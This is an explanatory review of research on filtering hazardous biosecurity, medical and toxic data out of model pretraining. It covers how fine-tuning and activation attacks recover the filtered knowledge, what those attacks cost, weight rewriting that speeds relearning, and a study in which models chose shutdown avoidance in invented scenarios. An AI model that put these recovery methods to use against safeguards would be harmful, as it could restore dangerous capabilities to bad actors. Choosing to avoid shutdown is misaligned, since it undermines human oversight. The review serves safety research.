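Before testing what their filtered models knew, O'Brien and colleagues revised WMDP's biosecurity test because many questions could be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When three other AI models were given the options without the questions, all three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The researchers removed those 405 and kept the other 868 as a harder multiple-choice test. In a second test, the model rates how likely each answer is without being shown the others, so it can't find the right one by comparing them.

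| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models have to rate each answer separately, they do about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they still beat guessing by 9 or 10 points, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage is probably skill at multiple-choice tests, since it disappears when the models can't compare the options. It could also be patchy knowledge, enough to rule out a bad answer but not to produce a good one.

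Another possible explanation for the low scores was that the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The weak filter's higher average score comes mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves models in general.

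The conditions favoured filtering, though. The filter was trained on labelled papers that included the ones the exam questions were based on. Few developers would have examples so closely matched to the danger they worry about. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, because the team stopped training once it passed 50% on the full biosecurity exam and spent the rest of the budget on more filtering experiments. A more capable model might infer more hazardous knowledge from the text that a filter leaves in.

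### Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

To test whether the models would stay ignorant, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the papers that WMDP's makers had labelled. These papers were good training data for an attacker because the WMDP questions came from the same collection. The runs went up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study of this kind that the team could find.

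The models protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model when the experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues' summary on EleutherAI's blog. The test therefore doesn't show how much more training a full recovery would take.

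That is a long attack by the field's standards, but the models were pretrained on about 1,800 times as many tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried attacks that disturb a model's activations without changing its weights. These raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but didn't work when the models had to rate each answer separately. The team suspects that the attacks brought out general tricks for choosing between options, not knowledge of biology. If so, the models were still ignorant, and the multiple-choice format made them look more knowledgeable than they were.

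O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods, hoping this would work better than leaving them ignorant. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrite the labelled papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and the other with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The models seemed slightly slower to relearn the real material, but overall adding the false papers worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the exam scores. The team thinks that even false biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also suspect that thousands of separately invented errors didn't form a coherent false belief.

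The researchers describe the result on their blog as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on high-quality data, but hope it will be enough against people who have little data. Users can also get around the filter by putting the hazardous text in the prompt.

### Filtering single words

*Deep Ignorance* filters out whole documents, which discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous and leaves hazardous text in when the classifier misses a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested a finer method by removing medical content from training data token by token. Radford had seen years earlier how little text a model needs to learn something. GPT-2, a language model he and others at OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019, picked up some basic French from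 phrases quoted on those pages.

Medical text was scattered through the training data in the same way. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A classifier that judged whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Filtering by document therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in many of the documents it kept.

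To filter single tokens, Rathi and Radford needed labels for single tokens, which nobody had. They got them from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in an open-weight model from Google. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled as medical. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only one word is medical on its own. Running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier to do the filtering.

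They then handled the marked tokens in one of two ways. With *masking*, the model still reads the token but is not trained to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each kind of data. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in science and the humanities stayed about the same, except in biology, the subject closest to medicine, where they fell slightly. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology scores less than filtering documents did.

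A model trained with removal could write answers that read like medical advice but lacked accurate medical content. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it explained that a cold involves "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C. It also advised regular lung cleaning against lung cancer.

The filtered models could still learn to refuse, though some researchers had worried that a model can't decline questions about a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

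### What the 7,000-fold figure means

The study's best-known result is that removing medical tokens from the largest model's training data caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. This figure doesn't measure an attack, so it doesn't mean that an attacker would have to work 7,000 times harder.

It measures how ignorant the model is before anybody tampers with it. Rathi and Radford used the model's *loss* on medical articles, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. Then they asked how much training an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to be equally bad:

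slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_unfiltered

The slowdown is C_filtered, the compute used to train the filtered model, divided by C_unfiltered, the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, a slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after one hour.

Expressed in computing, a moderate difference in loss becomes a huge number, because loss falls very slowly as training grows. For unfiltered models it follows a curve of roughly the form

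L = k · C^(−α)

where k is a constant and α is small. Take α = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. Cutting the computing by a factor of 7,000 then raises the loss by about 56%. Rathi and Radford put the slowdown from filtering whole documents at around 30, which at the same α corresponds to a loss about 19% higher. The first slowdown is more than 200 times the second, but the first increase in loss is only about three times the second.

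The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. The models in the study span about two orders of magnitude of compute, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so Rathi and Radford apparently had to extend the curve well below their smallest model to find the matching unfiltered one. The trend is better supported, since the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

### A 13-fold advantage under fine-tuning

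Rathi and Radford ran a separate experiment to measure how much fine-tuning an attack requires. They fine-tuned each protected model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did, and counted the tokens used. For comparison, they made an ordinary model unlearn medicine with RMU, the method from the WMDP paper.

At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the model trained with token removal took 13 times as many tokens as restoring the unlearned model. Restoring the model trained with masking took 3 times as many, and restoring the one trained on filtered documents took 1.5 times as many.

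The figure of 13 is much smaller than the 7,000 partly because it compares two protected models, whereas the 7,000 compares a protected model with an unprotected one. The attacker also starts with a trained model and trains it only on medical text, which makes up just a small part of the data in an ordinary training run.

The unlearned model also shows that ignorance at release is a poor guide to how well a model resists fine-tuning. At first, its loss on medical text was three times that of the model trained with removal, so by that measure it was far more ignorant. But its loss fell sharply within a few steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect of models that have to learn the subject.

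The 1.5-fold advantage of document filtering is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which document filtering beat circuit breaking more than tenfold. The studies differ in subject, model size, the safeguard they compared with filtering and how they measured recovery, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. Leakage is a plausible explanation. O'Brien's word list caught nearly every relevant document, and research on dangerous pathogens is concentrated in a small share of documents. Medicine appears in most documents, including many that Rathi and Radford's document classifier let through.

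*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has other results that suggest leaks weaken a filter considerably. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Delaying filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting it to flag far more text, but the model then got worse at everything unless they also trained a larger one. Leaks may partly explain why OpenAI detected no benefit from the filter it used for gpt-oss, which left a lot of biology in the data.

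The effect of size is less reassuring under fine-tuning than at release. Larger models needed a smaller share of their training compute to recover the hazardous knowledge, whether it had been filtered out or unlearned. The share fell faster for unlearning, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with size, but filtering also became easier to undo by this measure. Maiwald and colleagues later found the opposite trend in protein models.

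Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that filtering works better on larger models only up to a point. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their experiments can't rule this out because their largest model is far smaller than the models companies now publish.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a test at Anthropic on a model they call medium-sized. The filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the remaining documents and another on the same amount of unfiltered data.

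On hazardous questions from WMDP, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they count from the 25% that guessing would score:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. At the chosen threshold, it showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The experiment therefore shows that a company can filter this material selectively. It provides little evidence of how much a filter would remove from a model with extensive knowledge, because the ordinary model scored less than nine points above guessing.

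Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by an AI model. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck what the small model had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the AI-written test documents. A developer who relied on the classifier's test score would have chosen the worse filter and discovered the mistake only after training a model.

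The team left fine-tuning for later work, so their result is evidence only about how much hazardous knowledge a filtered model contains on release. The evidence that this knowledge stays out of language models after fine-tuning still comes mainly from the two other studies.

### Less than 100 dollars

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing at current prices. Several of these researchers work at the AI Security Institute, as do some of O'Brien's co-authors.

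On one reading, *Deep Ignorance* reports that its four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two chips. A single run of the more demanding kind would then take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Training one of the models from scratch took more than 15,000 chip-hours.

The figure covers only computing and assumes the attacker already has suitable texts and the skill to use them. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien reports that the filtered models were still behind at that point. The figure is therefore the cost of the longest reported attack on these models, which restored only some of the knowledge. The 17 hours could also be the time for each run instead of all four, which would put the cost above 100 dollars and close to the 200 given in the essay on falling costs.

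These corrections hardly change the conclusion, because even if full recovery took ten times as much training, the computing would still cost less than many laptops. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that computing is a weak barrier, and both teams expect that anyone with enough good data can restore the filtered knowledge. They therefore disagree less than a headline of "under 100 dollars" suggests.

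### Whether ignorance slows relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further in a paper from the same month, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They question whether ignorance is why the filtered models resist fine-tuning, and argue that the absence of hazardous information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, one of the defences that later failed outside tests.

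They illustrate the argument with a model that has a single weight, a. Its input x is either 1 or −1, it outputs a · x, and the task is to repeat the input. Suppose the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and carries no information about the right answer, so the model is perfectly ignorant. Its loss is

L = ½ (a − 1)²

At a = 0 the model has none of the knowledge, but the slope of this curve is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes the model perfect.

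The reverse can happen too. In another example, the model sees one hazardous fact early in training and then a long run of harmless material, which shrinks the fact's effect on its answers towards zero. But the weight that stores the fact is still very slightly positive or negative, and its sign is enough to recover the fact completely. How much information a model holds and how fast it relearns are therefore separate properties.

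If a model meets the definition of erasure that Deeb and Roger proposed, people can't extract the erased fact from it, but the definition doesn't limit how quickly they could teach the model that fact again.

Rosati and colleagues saw something similar in a very small language model that sorted news stories by topic. A version that had learned certain topics and then unlearned them took about 250 steps to relearn them. A version that had never had this training learned them in about 75 steps, while a network with random weights still hadn't learned them after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the version without the training was also much worse at the topics it was supposed to keep. But the result fits the idea that general pretraining gives a model much of what it needs to learn a new subject.

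The more contentious claim is about *Deep Ignorance* itself. Models with different weights can give exactly the same answers to every question but learn at different speeds when fine-tuned. Rosati and colleagues altered the weights of O'Brien's unfiltered and strongly filtered models to change how fast they learn without changing their answers, which takes little compute and no hazardous data. They then briefly fine-tuned each model on WMDP questions.

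| Model | Score on the questions used for fine-tuning | Score on 100 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used for fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite way made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, even though its training data hadn't changed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance to fine-tuning reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model, and that filtering may do little or nothing to slow an attacker.

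The runs are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. They lasted 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study, and the researchers repeated each one only three times. The filtered model caught up only on questions it was trained on. It was still six points behind on the 100 questions left out of its training, though with so few questions, chance alone can shift a score by several points.

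They also trained the models on exam questions, while O'Brien and colleagues had used scientific papers. Other models can answer nearly a third of WMDP's biosecurity questions from the answer options alone. A model can therefore raise its score considerably by learning to pick the option that looks most likely to be right. That skill isn't hazardous knowledge, and no filter would remove it, so the experiment doesn't separate relearning biology from learning to take the test.

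The comparison is also uneven. Rosati's argument implies that a fair test would compare the fastest-learning version of each model, because an attacker can choose which version to use. The experiment includes a faster version of the filtered model but only the original and a slower version of the unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model could also be made to learn faster, some of the gap between the two might return.

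Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues more carefully describe their result as a limit on what a developer can certify, and they accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. This narrower claim is well supported, since they give a proof and a single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. A developer can't conclude that a model will be slow to relearn a subject just because its training data left the subject out, and has to fine-tune the model to find out.

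Such tests should also allow for an attacker who rewrites the model first, which O'Brien's didn't. It is unclear how much this would have changed the result. In the short runs, the rewritten filtered model reached 60% on the practised questions after 125 steps instead of 150. A gain of that size wouldn't obviously close a gap that remained after 10,000 steps, but the effect might build up over a longer attack. Repeating the original experiment with the fastest-learning version of each model, training on the papers and testing without the guessable questions, would show much more clearly how much of the resistance comes from the filter.

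## Whether filtering lasts in biological models

Developers also filter the training data of open-weight protein and DNA models. The evidence on fine-tuning is in some ways better for these models than for language models. Many of them are small, so researchers can train the same model many times on different data. Sequence databases record which organism each entry came from, which makes it easier to decide what to remove.

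### Models that read proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A *protein language model* learns from millions of these strings. In a common design, the model is trained to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. To do this well, it has to learn patterns left by evolution, such as which amino acids a protein can't function without. *Genome models* learn in a similar way from DNA, which has only four letters.

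Biologists use these models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, to predict a protein's shape or to draft new sequences. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, can identify mutations that cause disease. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, researchers have also used the model to design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria and might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

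Developers usually publish biological models with open weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released the weights, code and training data for the model in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* so that other scientists could examine it and build on it. Biologists often build on models by fine-tuning them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing one. The most common starting point by far is ESM-2, a family of protein models. A safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would therefore defeat much of the purpose of publishing the weights.

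Refusal training makes little sense for a model that completes sequences instead of answering questions. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have only begun to explore which other safeguards from language models would carry over. Filtering is therefore the usual choice, and developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing the weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

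### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Brixi and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect *eukaryotes* (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans) from Evo 2's training data, but kept those of bacteriophages. The resulting model predicted the genomes of the removed viruses poorly. Its estimates of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and it did about as well as chance when the team tried to make it generate such proteins. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

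ESM3-open is a 1.4-billion-parameter protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe its safeguards in the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. They removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data that resembled viral proteins or came from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Users can also prompt the model with keywords, and the team deleted the 14% related to viruses and toxins.

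ESM3-open was worse than an unfiltered twin at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.28 for the twin and 0.17 for the filtered model, which did no better than a standard table of which amino acids tend to replace one another. For other proteins, the correlation barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Filtering made less difference to predicting the shapes of viral proteins, where the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

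Both teams ran these tests on the models as released, before any fine-tuning.

### The ESM-2 experiment

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested both the filter and its durability in October 2026. They trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some saw all the data, and the others had one of four filters, each removing everything that the next one did and more:

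- all viral proteins, plus closely related proteins from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans

The widest filter removed 4.8% of the entries in the database, and the narrowest removed 0.11%. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained models only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by each of the two widest filters.

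They gave the models three kinds of test. In *letter prediction*, the model fills in hidden amino acids, and its loss is

L = −average of ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the right amino acid. In *mutation prediction*, it ranks mutations by how much harm they do to a protein. The score is 1 if its ranking matches the laboratory's and 0 if the two are unrelated. In *contact prediction*, the researchers use the model's internal processing to work out which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

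Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins on all three measures, though not at every size. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the unfiltered model gave the right amino acid about 17% more probability on average (e^0.161 ≈ 1.17). On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, a change of less than 1% in that probability. Contact prediction for viral proteins fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models, while for other proteins it improved slightly in the two largest.

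At 650 million parameters, widening the filter also did no noticeable harm outside viral proteins. The widest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and did 1.6 times as much damage to letter prediction on viral proteins. Developers of language models can rarely filter so widely with so little harm to other abilities.

However, the loss was very uneven across viruses. Among the families with enough test sequences to compare, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in letter prediction. They were also the only family with a clear loss in mutation prediction. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could remove the most ability there. For viruses that ESM-2 models predict poorly anyway, filtering may provide very little protection.

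### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld, and the models regained nearly all the lost ability. A few laboratory tests still showed a gap between the recovered model and its unfiltered version, of at most 0.136 on the mutation score. The two models also behaved almost identically after further training on laboratory measurements, so the recovery was more than a superficial match on one test. Performance on non-viral proteins fell slightly, by roughly a tenth or less of what the model regained on viral ones.

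The table shows the damage done by filtering and the cost of undoing it, based on the study's price of $4 per hour for a chip.

| Parameters | Drop in viral mutation score | Cost to recover letter prediction | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | No clear drop | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | No clear drop | $1–$1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | $14–$15 | $2–$4 |
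| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47–$79 | $16–$23 |

The results across model sizes are encouraging for filtering, because unfiltered models get better at viral proteins as they grow, while filtered models improve much less. Between the smallest and largest size, the unfiltered model's viral mutation score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or about 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. Recovery also takes more computing in larger models, because they need more for each token and have a wider gap to close. Larger models learn faster, so Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer tokens, but the faster learning didn't make up for the wider gap.

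The amounts in the table are still tiny. At every size, letter prediction recovered within less than half a percent of the number of tokens used in pretraining. The cost rises fiftyfold, but from only about a dollar. It is no obstacle at the sizes the team tested, and specialised biological models are popular partly because they are small.

The trend is also uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and they checked the largest one at only four points during fine-tuning, which is why its range is so wide. They also pretrained their models much less than the original ESM-2 models were, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. Longer pretraining would probably have widened the gap, and perhaps increased the fine-tuning needed to close it.

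Recovery took a larger share of the original training as the protein models grew, but a smaller share as Rathi and Radford's language models grew. Nobody has explained the difference, but it may come from how each study set its training budget. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. If a developer trains larger models on more data, the same amount of relearning becomes a smaller share of the original training, even if it costs more in dollars.

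Recovery was also more complete than in language models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed unfiltered ones after the longest attack, while the filtered protein models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts. The withheld proteins were close to ideal training data because they came from the same viral families as the tests. An attacker could assemble a similar dataset, since most of the relevant protein data is public.

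The results measure how well models perform on viral proteins, and no benchmark yet translates that ability into a risk of harm. The study also leaves out models that can look up related proteins while they run. Filtering may be less effective for those models, since a user could supply the missing proteins without training the model further.

### Evo 2 without a twin

In 2025, Black and colleagues tried to undo the filter in Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on bacteriophages. They withheld some of their methods and their code because of the risk of misuse.

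They measured *perplexity*, which is e^L, where L is the loss on predicting the next letter of DNA. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters has a perplexity of 4. On twelve human viruses left out of the fine-tuning, the released model had a median perplexity of 3.83, hardly better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on bacteriophages had 3.73, and the version fine-tuned on human viruses had 3.55. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant, so the improvement on unfamiliar viruses may have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the human virus data.

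A second test, which gave clearer results, measured how well the versions could predict which mutations help the virus that causes Covid-19 escape antibodies. None of them had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The released model and the bacteriophage version did no better than guessing. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, far below the 0.8 of a tool built for the purpose.

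The 0.59 could be a full recovery or a small part of one because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Finding out would require repeating its pretraining on unfiltered data, and even the smaller version of Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as each model in the ESM-2 study. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning can restore some ability, which refutes any claim that filtering blocks that ability completely.

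The study may also understate what fine-tuning can do. The team used a cut-down version of the model because they had limited computing power, and they tested only its predictions, not the sequences it could generate.

Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about genome models in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases, such as when a model could generalise from one species to another in the same genus. They also found signs that a filtered model may have some of the excluded knowledge before any fine-tuning.

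### Controlling the data

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them, may be necessary. Withholding the models gives up the openness that biologists value and may not work for long. The AI Security Institute has built a test of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological tools from limited public information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

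*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for controlling data. It argues that computing and code are now easy to get, while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. The plan sorts data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
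| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
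| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they can run code on the data but can't copy it out. Staff would check results before releasing them, and models trained on the most hazardous data would stay inside. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them, and the restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues add that such controls could make open models easier to defend, since a filtered model is less worrying if attackers can't get the data to retrain it.

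The protein study gives this some support. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, and training on the other viruses didn't make up for the missing data. Someone who couldn't get data on a family would therefore have trouble restoring the model's knowledge of it. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that controls should cover whole groups of related viruses, because a model may learn about a missing species from data on its relatives.

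But some of the lost ability could be recovered without viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, it regained between a third and two-thirds of what it had lost in viral mutation prediction. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still performed much better. The studies are also not fully independent, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on the protein study, the Evo 2 study and the proposal.

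Most of the data is already public, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that other people can fine-tune a filtered model on whatever is still on the web. Bloomfield and colleagues largely accept this objection, and their rules would cover only newly created data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

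Whether it is too late to control the data depends on which data matters most. The proposal assumes that the greatest danger comes from data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, much of which laboratories have yet to produce. If so, controls could still prevent much of the danger. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will fare, and that the proposed levels would need revising if this works well in general.

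The protein study's evidence on this assumption counts against the proposal. Sequences alone were enough for its models to recover their ability to predict mutations, without any measurements of what the viruses do. Such sequences fall mostly in level 1, the least restricted of the controlled levels, and are largely public. So the best evidence that a model depends on particular data concerns data that it is mostly too late to control. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on the new measurements in the upper levels, where controls could still work.

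## Which dangerous abilities can be separated out and removed

Even a filter that nobody could undo would protect only against abilities that depend on the text it removed. Some dangerous abilities depend on a few specialised documents, while others draw on nearly all of a model's training data.

A *fact* is something like the temperature at which a particular enzyme stops working. Few documents contain it, and a model trained on none of them can only guess. A *skill*, such as finding the mistake in a computer program, comes from training on a huge number of examples, nearly all harmless. A *disposition* is a tendency to do something, such as insult people or comply with harmful requests. It takes almost no special knowledge, since a model that can write a polite letter also has the vocabulary for a rude one.

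Serious misuse usually requires a model to have knowledge, skill and a willingness to help. To help someone break into a computer network, for example, a model has to know how the network's software works, be able to program, and be willing to assist. A developer could in principle block the attack by removing any one of these, so it makes sense to remove whichever is hardest to put back.

### Why filtering out toxic text can backfire

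Researchers who filter toxic text, such as insults and threats, out of training data are trying to change how a model tends to behave, and their results are mixed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that filtering could even make a model less safe. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. After the usual safety training, they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals by accident, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

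| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus invented refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages kept the information but put it in context. One turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Maini and colleagues conclude that "safety is not about censorship", because a model that has never seen harmful material hasn't learned how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering alone is modest, and may be partly because the safest pages also lacked much ordinary information.

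In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with about a billion parameters on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing. But pushing the models' activations away from toxicity as they generated text worked better on models trained on some 4chan text than on those trained on none.

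Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where v_i is the direction, of length 1, that stands for the concept inside the model. If E_i is near 1, pushing the model away from concept i also disturbs some other concept. If it is near 0, the concept can change on its own. In a very small test model, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has seen little abuse may therefore store the idea of abuse mixed up with unrelated ideas, which makes it harder to suppress cleanly.

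This benefit depends on whoever runs the model applying the steering. Someone who downloads the weights can leave it out, which makes the model more toxic than one trained on clean text. The finding is useful for a company that runs its own model, but it gives the developer of an open-weight model little reason to add toxic data if the concern is deliberate misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a model may need to know about bad behaviour to avoid it, but suspect that this applies only to how a model tends to behave, not to precise scientific knowledge. Such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model that lacks it can't answer correctly however willing it is. They tested this idea by attacking two of Maini's models. The filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to trick with a prompt full of examples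 of an assistant complying. They warn that such small models may not be representative. But the medical experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* fits their account, since removing medical facts made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions.

Newer evidence suggests that filtering can change some dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations. Each situation had one acceptable choice and one bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary data made the bad choice 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data cut this to 31%. Adding stories of AIs behaving well to the unfiltered data, where they made up about 1% of the total, cut it to 9%. The ordinary model and the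 one trained on the stories were then given the same safety training and tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the stories still made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

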